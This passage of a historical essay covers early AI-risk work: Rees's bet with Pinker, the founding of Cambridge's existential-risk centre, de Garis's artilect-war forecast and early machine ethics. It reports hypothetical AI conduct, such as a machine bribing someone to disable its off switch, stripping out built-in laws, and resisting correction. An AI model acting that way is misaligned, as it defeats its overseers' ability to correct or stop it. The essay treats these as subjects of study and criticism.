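Rees later took machines more seriously. In the 2014 lecture he asked whether robots would stay docile, and what would happen if a computer with a mind of its own got into the internet and regarded people as an encumbrance. He returned to these questions in *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future* (2015), where he agreed with those who thought AI already needed guidelines for responsible innovation. He also noted that cautious people expected machines to overtake human abilities in centuries rather than decades. His "worst nightmare" in 2014 was still biological, a fanatic with laboratory skills who believed there were too many people on the planet. By then he had worked for two years or more with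 colleagues who worried mainly about AI, which probably explains much of his greater concern about machines, although progress in deep learning had also made the subject look less remote.

### The bet with Steven Pinker

In 2002 Rees posted a prediction on Long Bets, a website for public wagers, that "bioterror or bioerror will lead to one million casualties in a single event". The event had to fall within a six-month period starting no later than December 31, 2020. Casualties included people who died or needed hospital treatment, but not indirect deaths.

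People have often described the bet as one about a million deaths, and Rees did so himself. In his 2018 book *On the Future*, he recalled putting the chance of a million deaths from biological error or terror by 2020 at 50 percent. This estimate is separate from his even odds for civilization and much bolder, because it covered only 17 years and one kind of disaster. The economist Robin Hanson, in *On the Future by Rees*, called it "crazy huge" and complained that he and many others would have bet against it if Rees had been willing to bet with non-celebrities.

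Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist known for books on the decline of violence, accepted the bet in 2017. Their joint article, Rees (2021), *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker: Wagering on catastrophe*, sets out the disagreement and gives the stake as $400, although *On the Future* gives it as $200. Pinker argued that few people want senseless destruction, that only a fraction of those have the skill and discipline to engineer a superbug, and that complicated plots tend to fail through mishap or betrayal. The record supported him, since the anthrax letters of 2001 had killed five people and the Soviet Union's accidental anthrax leak had killed 66. Rees replied that rare extreme events account for most of the risk, so many quiet years prove little, just as one crash can wipe out years of gains in financial markets.

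COVID-19 then killed far more people than the bet required. The terms excluded natural pandemics, so the outcome depended on whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. When the bet came due in January 2021, most experts thought the virus had come from an animal, but Rees and Pinker agreed to wait for better evidence. In 2022 they decided that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two of 11 named public health agencies had stated that a laboratory leak was more likely than not.

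The science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both men, predicted in December 2024 that none of the agencies would do so. One was China's, and another, Public Health England, no longer existed. In *The inside story of my Covid bio bet*, a letter replying to Ridley, Pinker explained that the rule came from the forecasting site Metaculus and wrote that he had won. Yet he had just told Ridley that he put the chance of a laboratory leak at 60 percent, and Rees also thought a leak had become the likelier explanation. Scientists who advised the World Health Organization reached the opposite view in June 2025. *COVID's origins*, a University of Nebraska Medical Center article by 23 of them, states that most of the peer-reviewed evidence points to an animal origin. Pinker won because of what the agencies were prepared to say, so the bet is poor evidence on whether Rees had misjudged the danger.

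### Nine years in high office

No research center followed the book for nine years, and the reason can't have been that Rees lacked influence. He was president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, from 2005 to 2010, and by 2011 he was also master of Trinity College, Cambridge. He had been active in the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament as a student and, in the 1980s, in the Pugwash Conferences, which Joy had wanted to extend to the new technologies. He moved from full-time research into science policy in 2005 and kept pressing Cambridge to engage with large policy questions, according to *CSER's 10 Year Anniversary* (CSER, 2021), an account by the center he eventually co-founded.

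Before anyone proposed a center at Cambridge, Rees was also in contact with people who studied catastrophe. He wrote the foreword to Bostrom and Cirkovic's collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008). In the foreword he observed that people fret about carcinogens in food and train crashes while ignoring much larger dangers. Bostrom had by then been running an institute at Oxford for three years, which showed that a university would house such a center.

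### The taxi ride of 2011

The proposal came from Huw Price, an Australian philosopher who was about to become Bertrand Russell professor at Cambridge. Price (2013) recounts in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* that he shared a taxi in Copenhagen in the summer of 2011 with Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind the video-calling service Skype. Tallinn told him that he spent much of his time trying to improve humanity's odds, and that he thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from heart disease or cancer.

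Price had heard of the intelligence explosion but had never met anyone who treated it as urgent, least of all someone from the software business. He already knew Rees, and thought he could act as "a kind of catalyst" between Rees and Tallinn and their circles. He took Tallinn to dinner at Trinity, and the three agreed to set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). They used "existential risks" to mean, roughly, catastrophic risks to the human species from its own technology.

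Tallinn has said in interviews that he became concerned after reading Yudkowsky's essays online in the late 2000s, so his alarm did not come from Rees's book. He later met Yudkowsky and gave money to the Singularity Institute. Some ideas from the Institute's circle also reached Price. His article describes "dumb optimizers", machines that pursue a simple goal such as making furniture and seize the resources people need to live, as the machine does in Bostrom's paperclip example.

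Price himself was less pessimistic than Tallinn had been in the taxi. His own case rested on three claims:

1. The level of human intelligence is an accident of biology, limited by such things as the size of the birth canal and the energy a body can spare.
2. That intelligence is what gave people control of their environment.
3. Technology will probably escape those limits, either by altering human minds or by building machines that do the same work better.

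Price saw no good grounds for confidence that people would fare well, and he concluded that this was enough to justify study, even though the argument doesn't establish that the result will be bad. A Cambridge zoologist he consulted told him that designer bacteria were the greatest worry and that the risk from AI seemed far-fetched.

The University of Cambridge's 2012 announcement of the proposed center opened with Good's 1965 paper and Tallinn's fears about AI, and mentioned Rees only later, as the third member of the alliance. Price argued in the announcement that continuing to regard these risks as science fiction was itself dangerous, because nobody would investigate them seriously. He wanted Cambridge to give them "prominence and academic respectability".

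Tallinn recalled on the tenth anniversary of the taxi ride that in 2011 the subject had lacked money, talented researchers and a reputation. Tallinn provided seed money and a sense of urgency. Price made the introduction and held a philosophy chair from which he could organize. Rees brought his name, his connections in science and government, and his long-standing interest in biological dangers. Tallinn later partly credited the field's better reputation to having a center with "Cambridge University" and "existential risk" in its title.

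Even so, the center's first postdoctoral researchers did not arrive until September 2015, about three years after its launch and twelve after Rees's book.

### What the center worked on

The founders came together over AI, but it did not dominate the research that followed. CSER's *About us* lists four areas: biological risks, environmental risks, risks from AI, and the management of extreme technological risk in general. The workshop topics it names are the Biological Weapons Convention, gene drives (which spread an engineered gene through a wild population) and advances in biological engineering. Workshops that CSER helped run at the Vatican contributed to the pope's 2015 letter on climate change.

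The center claims to have helped establish long-term AI safety as a field. As evidence, it cites its part in organizing the 2015 Puerto Rico conference and the 2016 launch of a sister institution, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, with £10 million for ten years. Both are ways of bringing people together, not technical results on controlling machines. Much of Cambridge's later work on AI was based at the sister center.

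At the 2021 anniversary, the founders and staff discussed biological risk and climate change in depth. By then the centre had begun to correct Rees's earlier warning about biological risk. Lalitha Sundaram, a synthetic biologist and one of the earliest postdocs, thought it very unlikely for the time being that a single terrorist could kill large numbers of people. The panel noted that states had run the largest weapons programs, and that bioterrorism had perhaps received too much attention over the previous twenty years.

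In early 2025 the center's website listed fourteen full-time staff. Since 2023 the center has been part of the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity, along with the Leverhulme Centre and a third center, which studies AI inspired by human abilities. The Leverhulme Centre's original ten years of funding run to about 2026.

### Founder or sponsor

The center describes its history as a delayed response to a warning. In its account, Rees gave the warning at the start of the century, and in 2012 he and the other two founders set out to act on it. This account has some merit. Engineered pathogens, his main fear, became one of the center's main subjects, and its staff have produced work that others use, including a paper with more than 500 citations by 2021.

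The order of events suggests that Rees played a smaller role. He had his book and his positions at the Royal Society and Trinity, and he already knew Price, but nobody founded a center until Price met Tallinn. Price wrote that AI was the risk "that got me into this business", and he would have had no obvious reason to approach Rees if he hadn't met Tallinn. Price and Tallinn would still have had a reason to start something without Rees, though they would probably have found Cambridge harder to persuade. Rees lent his standing to a concern about AI that others had brought to him. He has a better claim to be a founder on biological risk, because he had been warning about it for a decade.

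The center was also not a fully independent route to AI safety, because the founder who cared most about AI had learned to worry about it from Yudkowsky. If the Singularity Institute had never existed, Rees might still have ended up with a center at Cambridge, perhaps after COVID-19, which he said had helped people take the study of global risks seriously. That center would most likely have studied pandemics and climate change.

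## Hugo de Garis and his predicted war over machine minds

Unlike Joy and Rees, who warned about machines that other people might build, Hugo de Garis was trying to build them himself. Born in Australia in 1947, he studied mathematics and physics, worked in the computer industry, and took a doctorate in AI at Brussels in his forties. For most of the next two decades he worked on an artificial brain while telling journalists that such work could lead to a war that killed billions. In *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2001), a draft of the book he published in 2005, he wrote that he would be proud to be the father of the artificial brain but dreaded becoming the "father of gigadeath". He used "gigadeath" to mean deaths in the billions and "artilect", from "artificial intellect", to mean a machine of godlike intelligence.

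### The CAM-Brain project

De Garis's method grew out of his doctoral work on neural networks, which are sets of simple units, or artificial neurons, that pass signals to one another through connections of different strengths. His networks had 16 neurons, each linked to itself and all the others, for a total of 256 connections. He wrote the strength of each connection as eight binary digits, so a string of 2,048 digits described a whole network. He did not try to work out the right string. He evolved it:

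1. Generate 100 random strings and build a network from each.
2. Let each network move a pair of simulated legs, and measure how far they walk.
3. Discard the strings that do badly and copy those that do well.
4. Flip a few digits in the copies at random or swap sections between them, and test again.

After hundreds of rounds, he had a network that could make the legs walk. He evolved other networks to make turns, detect signals and choose between actions, and began to think of a large enough collection of them as a brain. But his computer slowed down once he had about a dozen. In 1992 an engineer told him about chips that users could rewire by sending them a string of digits. De Garis saw that he could run the evolution on the chip, at electronic speed. The next year he joined ATR, a research laboratory in Kyoto. Most researchers then worked with tens or hundreds of artificial neurons, but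 he announced that he would build a brain with a billion by 2001.

CAM stands for "cellular automata machine". A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each of which updates its state at every clock tick based on its own state and its neighbors'. De Garis wrote roughly 11,000 rules that made trails of cells grow across a flat grid and carry signals like nerve fibers, then some 60,000 for a three-dimensional version. Felix Gers, a German student, simplified the design in 1996 to fit on chips, and Michael Korkin, an engineer in Colorado, built the machine. It evolved a network of about 1,000 neurons in a few seconds and had room for 64,000 such networks, or about 75 million neurons.

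That was about a thirteenth of what de Garis had promised, and it was only the machine's capacity. Nobody had yet evolved the 64,000 networks or worked out how to connect them. Some networks would not evolve at all, and de Garis called the process a "black art" because he had no theory to guide him. In an article for Times Higher Education around the end of 1999, he said that the finished brain would control a robot kitten. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who admired the project, described a more basic limit in a profile titled *Hugo de Garis*. The user had to specify exactly what output a network should give for each input, which is possible for detecting a moving line but hard for something like learning to deal with other minds.

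### From Starlab to Xiamen

In February 2000 de Garis moved to Starlab, a research company in Brussels, which bought one of the machines for $500,000. He later described what went wrong in an account that Broderick (2002) reposted in *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*. The first building had poor air conditioning, and turning on the machine often cut off the power. Starlab did not pay the full price, so the supplier switched the machine off over the internet. Starlab went bankrupt in mid-2001. De Garis had put $100,000 of his own money into the company and had seen the machine run for only about a month. His account gives one side of a bitter dispute, but it suggests that CAM-Brain ended before anyone learned whether the method could produce a brain.

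De Garis then moved to Utah State University, where his group turned to quantum computing. He claimed that quantum algorithms could test every possible string at once, making evolution unnecessary, but this was too hopeful. A quantum computer can represent all the strings together, but reading the result gives only one of them, and the best general search method cuts the number of steps to roughly its square root. For strings of 2,048 digits, that still leaves about 2^1024 steps.

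By 2008 he was at Xiamen University in China with a grant of 3 million yuan, a little over $400,000, for a four-year "China-Brain Project". He planned to build a brain from 15,000 evolved networks, less than a quarter of the number he had intended for the kitten. He retired in 2010, before the four years were up.

### The argument for an artilect war

De Garis had been predicting a conflict over artilects since 1989. He set out the argument most compactly in a 2008 conference paper, also called *The Artilect War*:

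1. The technology of this century will make artilects possible.
2. Humanity will split into Cosmists, who want to build them, and Terrans, who do not.
3. Both sides will think the stakes justify killing, and the Terrans will have to strike before artilects are too strong to stop.
4. A major war with late twenty-first-century weapons will kill billions.

De Garis based the first step on a calculation. The brain has about 10^11 neurons with 10^4 connections each, so at 10 bits per second per connection, it processes 10^16 bits per second. He expected computers to store one bit on each atom by about 2020, so that a handheld object would hold 10^24 bits. If each atom switched 10^15 times a second, the object would process roughly 10^40 bits per second by his rounding, or 10^24 times as many as the brain.

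Commercial chips were nowhere near one bit per atom in 2020, and counting switches measures speed rather than intelligence. De Garis recognized the second problem. He noted that the supercomputers of 2008 nearly matched the brain's rate without being intelligent, and he relied on neuroscience to supply what they lacked. But the argument depends only on machines clearly surpassing people, which looks far more plausible now than it did in 2001.

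De Garis's evidence for the split came from his lectures. He asked audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk of extermination, and they usually divided somewhere between 60/40 and 40/60. People who attend such a lecture are an unusual sample, and raising a hand commits them to nothing. De Garis also noticed that most of them, like him, felt torn, which is little evidence that they would form two camps willing to go to war. He rejected the idea that people could avoid the choice by adding artilect parts to their own brains. He argued that a grain of such material would do nearly all the thinking, so Terrans would hate these "Cyborgs" as much as they hated artilects.

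In the third step, the Terrans decide to sacrifice a few million Cosmists to save billions of people. This reasoning works only if the death toll stays in the millions. If a first strike leads to a war that kills billions, as de Garis predicted, the Terrans cause much of the disaster they fear, and an enforced ban looks far better.

In the book's scenario, the United Nations responds to a series of accidents by trying to ban machines above a safe level of intelligence, and probably every country eventually agrees. War comes because a few hundred Cosmists secretly settle on an asteroid, posing as miners or a religious order, and develop weapons that can devastate the earth. De Garis offered this only as a sample, but it shows how much has to happen before a disagreement becomes a war. He also compared the coming conflict to the one between capitalism and communism, in which both sides feared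 a first strike but neither launched one.

De Garis predicted billions of deaths by extending a graph of past wars, which rose from about 1 million dead in the Napoleonic Wars to 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. Three wars are too few to establish a trend, and the choice of wars matters. The Taiping Rebellion in China killed at least 20 million people in the 1850s and 1860s by common estimates, far above the curve. Nuclear weapons already make a toll in the billions conceivable, but a graph of past deaths cannot show that such a war will happen.

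A reader of de Garis's website raised a more basic problem, which de Garis said made him think more than any other question he received. The reader argued that if machines go from the first signs of real intelligence to explosive growth within a few years, nobody will have time to form parties, let alone armies. De Garis agreed that there would then be no war between Cosmists and Terrans, but he expected the process to take decades because the brain is so complex. His forecast therefore depends on slow progress. If progress is fast, the machines' behavior will determine the outcome.

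### Why the warning left little to research

De Garis believed that nobody could make the behavior of evolved machines reliably safe. He usually did not try to understand the circuits he evolved. He considered this evolution's great strength, because it let engineers produce things too complex for them to design, but it also meant they could not guarantee what those things would do. He thought built-in laws like Asimov's would fail because random changes would alter the circuits that held them, and a clever machine could remove them anyway. He thought an off switch would fail because the machine could bribe someone to disable the switch, perhaps with a cure for cancer. Even testing a machine of human intelligence might be dangerous, in his view.

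De Garis briefly considered whether people could work out how evolved circuits function, a question someone else might have treated as a research problem. He thought a determined person could trace how a single network worked, step by step, but that the work would be tedious and of little help in designing others. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks work inside, later took on much the same task, partly to check whether AI systems are safe.

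De Garis instead sought publicity and work by philosophers. He helped found a small film company, Artilect Productions, because he thought few people would read his book. He called for a new branch of applied ethics to consider issues such as the rights of artilects, and tried to persuade the philosopher Peter Singer to write a book on the subject.

De Garis's sympathies made his warning harder to act on. He described himself as publicly Terran and privately Cosmist, and wrote that his "true goal" was for at least part of humanity to build artilects successfully. He thought it was too early to stop his own research. Readers he convinced could join the debate or help build the machines, but they learned of no work that would make the machines less dangerous.

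### The 2012 attack on the Singularity Institute

De Garis thought the Singularity Institute's goal of Friendly AI was impossible. In August 2012 he attacked the idea in an essay for the magazine of Humanity+, an organization of transhumanists, who want to use technology to extend human abilities. According to *Introduction by the Blog Author* (2013), he called the Institute the "singhilarity institute". 33rd Square's *Hugo De Garis Falls Out With The Transhumanists* (2012) summarized his five arguments and answered some of them.

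De Garis argued first that people cannot anticipate the motives of a creature trillions of trillions of times smarter than they are, and so cannot constrain it. The best reply is that designers would choose the machine's goals and so would not have to restrain it. Michael Anissimov, the Institute's media director according to Weird Things' *singularitarian rebukes the nerd rapture crowd* (2010), made this case in a passage quoted in Futurismic's *How I learned to stop worrying and love the Singularity*. He thought powerful machines would be much more likely to be friendly if their makers built in concern for people from the start.

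Predicting a machine's goal is also easier than predicting its actions. The people who wrote Wiener's checkers programs could not foresee every move, but they knew the programs would try to win. And a machine with a goal has a reason to protect it, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill. A commenter on *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* called the Gandhi argument questionable. Even if it is sound, it helps only if the designers have given the machine the right goal, and de Garis could fairly say that nobody knew how to do that.

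His second argument has held up best. He expected advanced AI to consist of enormous neural networks, so complex that no one could know what they would do without running them, and by then it might be too late. Today's leading AI systems are enormous neural networks that their developers only partly understand. But partial understanding is still useful, and developers can study weaker systems before they build stronger ones. If the first run of a powerful machine could be disastrous, that is a reason to start this work early.

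De Garis also claimed that funding the Institute was pointless because Terran politicians would outlaw artilects whatever the Institute said. 33rd Square considered this by far his weakest argument, since someone would build the machines anyway. De Garis had predicted this himself in his book, where Cosmists evade the ban and eventually win. If bans fail, people need to know how to make the machines safe.

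The fourth argument was that cosmic rays might alter molecular circuits and turn a friendly machine unfriendly. Cosmic rays do flip bits in ordinary computers, but engineers store extra digits that reveal and correct the errors. A machine that cared about its goals could take similar precautions. De Garis himself had predicted in a 2008 paper that artilects would use a kind of quantum hardware that is "robust against noise".

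Finally, he held that engineers would have to evolve artilects, and that evolution is inherently unpredictable. Ten years earlier he had predicted that quantum computing would largely replace evolutionary methods. Deep learning has since relied mainly on a different procedure, which adjusts connection strengths step by step to reduce errors. De Garis was still partly right, because that procedure also produces networks that nobody designed in detail.

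33rd Square granted that friendly AI might well be impossible, but thought it foolish to build artilects without trying to make them safe. De Garis's arguments show that making them safe is hard, not that it is impossible, and he offered no safer alternative.

### Reputation and successors

De Garis had no trouble getting attention. In the 1980s he had campaigned for men's liberation and appeared in the media more than 150 times, which he saw as training for promoting his ideas about artilects. But he called credibility his "most pressing problem". A literary agent found an early draft of the book "fantastical". Singer told de Garis he could not decide whether to see him as a "total flake" or a "genius ahead of his time". One of Goertzel's colleagues asked whether de Garis was truly insane.

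All this came before or around the time CAM-Brain collapsed, so the collapse did not create his reputation, but it did take away his best answer to it. He had hoped that his standing as a brain builder would make people take the warning seriously, and after 2001 he had no working brain to show them. By the time Danaylov interviewed him for *Hugo de Garis on AI* (2012), he was best known for his "doomsday book".

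Some people who shared his doubts about friendly AI saw even less reason to work on it. In *Humanity Won't Be Augmented, It Will Be Drowned*, de Garis (2012) accused transhumanists of childish optimism. Steve Richfield replied that anyone who believed in human-friendly AI must be too stupid to build it. He worried instead that such people would divert resources and lead to regulation of competent developers.

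De Garis's engineering had more lasting influence than his warning. Evolvable hardware, his name for evolving circuits directly on chips, became a small research field with its own conferences, and *Self-Organising Digital Circuits* (2026) still cites work on it. He had few chances to train successors in Japan, where his manager allowed only one person per project for most of his stay. Gers left after a year for a doctorate in Switzerland. None of de Garis's students or assistants appears to have continued his work on the artilect war.

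Goertzel came closest to being de Garis's successor. The two edited a special journal issue on artificial brains, according to a biographical note from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source* (Dambrot, 2011) lists him as both a research professor at Xiamen and an adviser to the Singularity Institute. Goertzel called the dilemma over artilects "real and inescapable", but he thought any future world war would more likely be about religion, money or national pride. His main project was OpenCog, an open-source effort to build a machine with general intelligence.

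## Machine ethics, a program that lasted on a different problem

De Garis's warning found an audience, but almost nobody carried it on. Machine ethics took shape in the same decade, and others soon continued the work because its founders had built small computer programs that other researchers could criticize and improve.

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, helped organize the first international symposium on machine ethics in the fall of 2005. It was hosted by AAAI, the main association of AI researchers in the United States. The proceedings (AAAI, 2005) contain 19 papers, on subjects including Asimov's laws, a mobile robot run on utilitarian principles and the legal status of machines. A special issue of the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems* followed in 2006, and *The status of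 machine ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2007) reviewed the symposium for a philosophy journal. Wendell Wallach of Yale and Colin Allen of Indiana University wrote about the subject for general readers in *Moral Machines*, released in late 2008 but dated 2009. The Andersons' edited volume, *Machine Ethics*, came out in 2011. By then the field had places to publish and some public money, including a National Science Foundation grant for the Andersons' early work.

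### Ethics for machines

In their introduction to *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson distinguish machine ethics from ethics for people who use machines. The latter makes those people responsible for preventing harm, while machine ethics tries to give the machine itself moral principles, or a way of finding them, so that it can resolve the dilemmas it faces.

The philosopher James Moor sorted machines into four kinds by the part ethics plays in them, as Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues describe in *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020). An assembly-line robot has a moral effect simply by taking someone's job. An autopilot is implicitly ethical because its engineers designed it to deliver passengers safely, though its program contains no moral principles. An explicitly ethical machine uses moral principles to make decisions. A full ethical agent can also justify its judgments, and so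 far only people qualify. Most machine ethicists wanted to build the explicit kind. The Andersons argued that such a machine could explain its decisions to people who doubted them and handle situations its programmers had not foreseen.

AI researchers had occasionally worked on preventing harm before. In 1994, for example, Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni proposed constraints for planning programs. The Andersons and their colleagues made moral decisions by machines a subject of its own, called machine ethics. They mostly assumed that a machine would follow whatever principle its programmers installed, and asked which principle to install and how to state it precisely enough for a machine to follow.

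Someone trying to control a superintelligence can't assume this. Such a machine could find actions its makers had never considered, might have learned a goal they hadn't intended, and could have reasons to resist correction. A researcher could spend a career on the Andersons' question without having to face any of these problems.

### MedEthEx, an adviser on refused treatment

The Andersons' first program, written with Chris Armen of Amherst College, was Jeremy, named after the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham. The user listed the possible actions and estimated how much pleasure or displeasure each would bring each person, on a scale from −2 to 2, and how likely that was (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). Jeremy multiplied the two numbers for each person and added up the results. For example, if an action was very likely (0.8) to delight one person (2) and unlikely (0.2) to annoy another mildly (−1),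 it scored 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.2 = 1.4. Jeremy recommended the action with the highest total.

In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) explain that they stopped judging actions by total pleasure because this can justify killing one unimportant person to save five important ones, which most ethicists reject. They turned instead to W. D. Ross, a British philosopher who held that people have several duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm, and that a stronger duty can override a weaker one. Ross left people to settle conflicts between duties by intuition. In Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, the Andersons say that the chance to fill this gap was a major reason the ethicist of the pair took up machine ethics. A problem in moral philosophy, rather than fear of intelligent machines, drew one of the founders to the field.

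Their second program, MedEthEx, dealt with one kind of case, in which a competent adult patient refuses a treatment that a health-care worker has recommended. The worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind, and has duties to avoid harm, do good and respect the patient's autonomy. An ethicist scores each action on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction, and says which action is right.

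In the first training case, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure an infection likely to kill him. His religion has long forbidden him to take medicine, so the ethicist considers the decision fully the patient's own and says the worker should accept it.

| Duty | Accept | Try again | Accept minus try again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | −2 | +2 | −4 |
| Doing good | −2 | +2 | −4 |
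| Respecting autonomy | +2 | −1 | +3 |

MedEthEx learned from the differences in the last column. It saw four cases with the right answer, and the same four with the actions swapped as examples of wrong answers. It then used inductive logic programming, a method that searches for logical rules, to find a rule that fitted all the right answers and none of the wrong ones. Let *h*, *b* and *a* be an action's lead over its rival on avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. The program learned to prefer the action if at least one of these conditions holds:

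- *a* ≥ 3
- *h* ≥ −1, *b* ≥ −3 and *a* ≥ −1
- *h* ≥ 1 and *a* ≥ −2
- *b* ≥ 3 and *a* ≥ −2

Accepting the religious patient's refusal meets the first condition, because *a* is 3. Trying again meets none, because its lead on autonomy is −3.

Another training case has the opposite answer, that the worker should try again to change the patient's mind. A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer. Accepting his refusal scores −1 on harm, −1 on benefit and +1 on autonomy, while trying again scores +1, +1 and −1. Trying again therefore scores 2 higher on both harm and benefit and 2 lower on autonomy, which meets the third condition. In plain words, the worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if it would lead to any harm or to a severe loss of benefit.

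The team said that a fixed weight for each duty could not express this, and simple algebra confirms that no pair of weights works on this scale. If a fully autonomous patient risks severe harm, three points of autonomy must outweigh four points of harm, so a point of autonomy must be worth more than a point of harm. If a patient whose refusal is less than autonomous risks mild harm, two points of autonomy must count for less than two points of harm, which requires the opposite.

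The achievement was still small. There were only 18 possible cases, because harm and benefit each had three levels and autonomy had two. The rule was to accept the patient's refusal in all nine cases where the decision was fully autonomous, and in two of the other nine. The right answers came from two medical ethicists' published judgments and the project's own ethicist, so nobody independent tested the rule. Much of the moral judgment also went into scoring the cases, and MedEthEx received only the scores. Someone had to decide that a decision based on long-standing religious belief is fully autonomous but one based on a false rumor is not, and that dying a few months early is a mild harm.

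The Andersons next used the rule in EthEl, a program for elder care. It reminded patients to take their medicine and notified a doctor when a refusal threatened enough harm. *Robot Be Good*, their article for general readers, urged that robots for the elderly learn to handle such everyday dilemmas. EthEl acted on its own conclusions, whereas MedEthEx only advised. But EthEl could do little except remind, wait or notify, and it could not rewrite its rule or find a new kind of action.

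### A small literature that kept growing

Machine ethics meets most of the definition of a research program, but it is weakest on the requirement that researchers build on one another's results. MedEthEx never got beyond an early prototype. *METHAD*, a later program for advising on medical ethics, starts from the same set of medical principles but replaces MedEthEx's learned rules with a network of causal links between the features of a case.

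Published surveys give a rough idea of the field's size. Tolmeijer and colleagues began with 706 search results, followed up references, and finished with 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines. They left out purely theoretical work, so the whole literature was considerably larger. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) covered only reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. The search found 605 results, and the review gives both 62 and 48 as the number of papers kept. The number of papers rose steadily after 2020 and peaked in 2023, the last full year covered.

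The two surveys looked for different things, so their totals can't be used to measure how fast the field grew. They do show that the field continued after its founders' first projects but stayed far smaller than AI safety has since become. Vishwanath and colleagues call machine ethics "not a very large area of research" and say that its position relative to alignment is unclear.

They also found that research groups rarely used the same tests. Two papers taught a program to play a vegan version of Pac-Man, in which eating ghosts is wrong. One team wrote a series of papers about a game in which players must put rubbish in a bin instead of throwing it at one another. Most groups compared their program with one that had no ethics, so readers could not tell whose method worked best. It is hard to build on earlier work without a way to measure progress, which may partly explain why twenty years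 of work produced many prototypes but few standard methods.

### What machine ethicists said about superintelligence

Several machine ethicists knew Joy's essay and offered their field as an answer to it. The Andersons wrote in 2007 that machine ethics might be a more realistic solution than relinquishment. They also addressed the fear that a machine would behave well at first and later turn selfish, replying that human selfishness may come from evolution and that machines need not share it. But Omohundro argued the following year that a machine need not be selfish to protect itself and gather resources.

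Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, considered some fears of a machine takeover far-fetched but thought those fears pointed to the consequences of poor design. Wallach and Allen also paid attention to nearer dangers. In December 2008 their blog, Moral Machines (2008), recommended an article on the ethics of lethal military robots.

Selmer Bringsjord, an AI researcher at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, answered Joy in a keynote talk at the 2005 symposium. He thought the future might well be dark, but that Joy had given no good reason to fear robots, and that people should instead fear what some humans might do with them. Bringsjord objected that Joy and Moravec treated a person as software that could run in any body, which he considered a very large assumption. He also thought nobody had made any progress toward explaining consciousness in terms of machines.

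When he published the talk, he added a separate argument that a mind is not a computer program:

1. If minds are programs, a worldwide effort to build a machine with human mental powers should succeed within some number of years, counting from 1950.
2. That many years have passed without success.
3. Minds are therefore not programs.

Bringsjord suggested that 50 years was enough, since no machine could yet converse like a sharp toddler. Language models now converse far better than a toddler, so 50 years was too short a deadline. He said his case against Joy did not depend on this argument, but his other objections, about consciousness and personal identity, do not remove the danger either. Wiener's bottle factory could ruin its owner without being conscious. Bringsjord was right that people might misuse robots, but that is no reason to think robots would stay under control when nobody misused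 them.

His constructive work came closer to AI safety. Bringsjord, Konstantine Arkoudas and Paul Bello (2006) asked how people could know in advance that a robot would obey the ethical codes its overseers had approved. They understood Joy's answer to be that people could not know. They proposed writing the codes in deontic logic, a formal language for obligation and permission, and having a computer prove that the robot would take only permitted actions. This gave researchers a problem to work on that Joy's essay had not. The method requires a robot whose decisions follow from logical rules, but today's neural networks do not work that way.

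One person, Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, tried to bring superintelligence into the 2005 symposium. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) observed that people have to live with the competitive motives evolution gave them but can choose the motives of the machines they build. He wanted a political movement to regulate the machines' motives. The symposium rejected the paper, but the organizers invited him to present a poster.

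In *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, Hibbard complained that the symposium had also rejected another paper on the practical challenges of intelligent machines, and had discussed Joy's concerns only to rebut them. He also objected that nearly every paper on building ethical machines relied on logic. He thought a machine that learned from experience might override rules expressed in logic, so designers should build ethics into the rewards it learns from. This is a rejected author's account, and it is slightly unfair. Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki, for instance, proposed that household robots gather moral opinions from the web and count them. But many of the papers in Vishwanath and colleagues' review, nearly two decades later, changed the reward as Hibbard had recommended.

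### Criticism from two directions

People concerned about superintelligence thought machine ethics was too modest. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, and Joshua Fox (2014) complained that most papers in the field only argued over which school of ethics to install, whether Kantian, utilitarian or Jewish, and discussed machines of roughly human intelligence or less. They wanted a science of safety engineering instead, with the goal of building machines that share human values and provably keep them while improving themselves.

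The complaint about superhuman machines is fair, but the one about endless argument is less so, because its examples include the Andersons, who had built working programs. Safety engineering does not avoid moral questions, because someone still has to say what people value.

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm of the Singularity Institute explained why a simple moral rule could be disastrous in a very powerful machine. They imagined a genie that would enforce whatever moral principles people gave it, exactly and everywhere. If told to maximize pleasure, it might fill the universe with digital minds that repeated a single pleasant experience. In a discussion for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher treated the genie as a version of the case for AI doom.

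As an adviser, Jeremy compared a few actions that a person had typed in, and a silly result did little harm because the person could ignore it. The same arithmetic would be dangerous in a superintelligence, which would search for its own actions and might find the highest total in one that no person would have thought to list. The Andersons had already rejected Jeremy's principle, but their replacement had the same limit. MedEthEx chose only between accepting a refusal and trying again, so it did not test whether its rule would remain sensible when a machine could do anything else.

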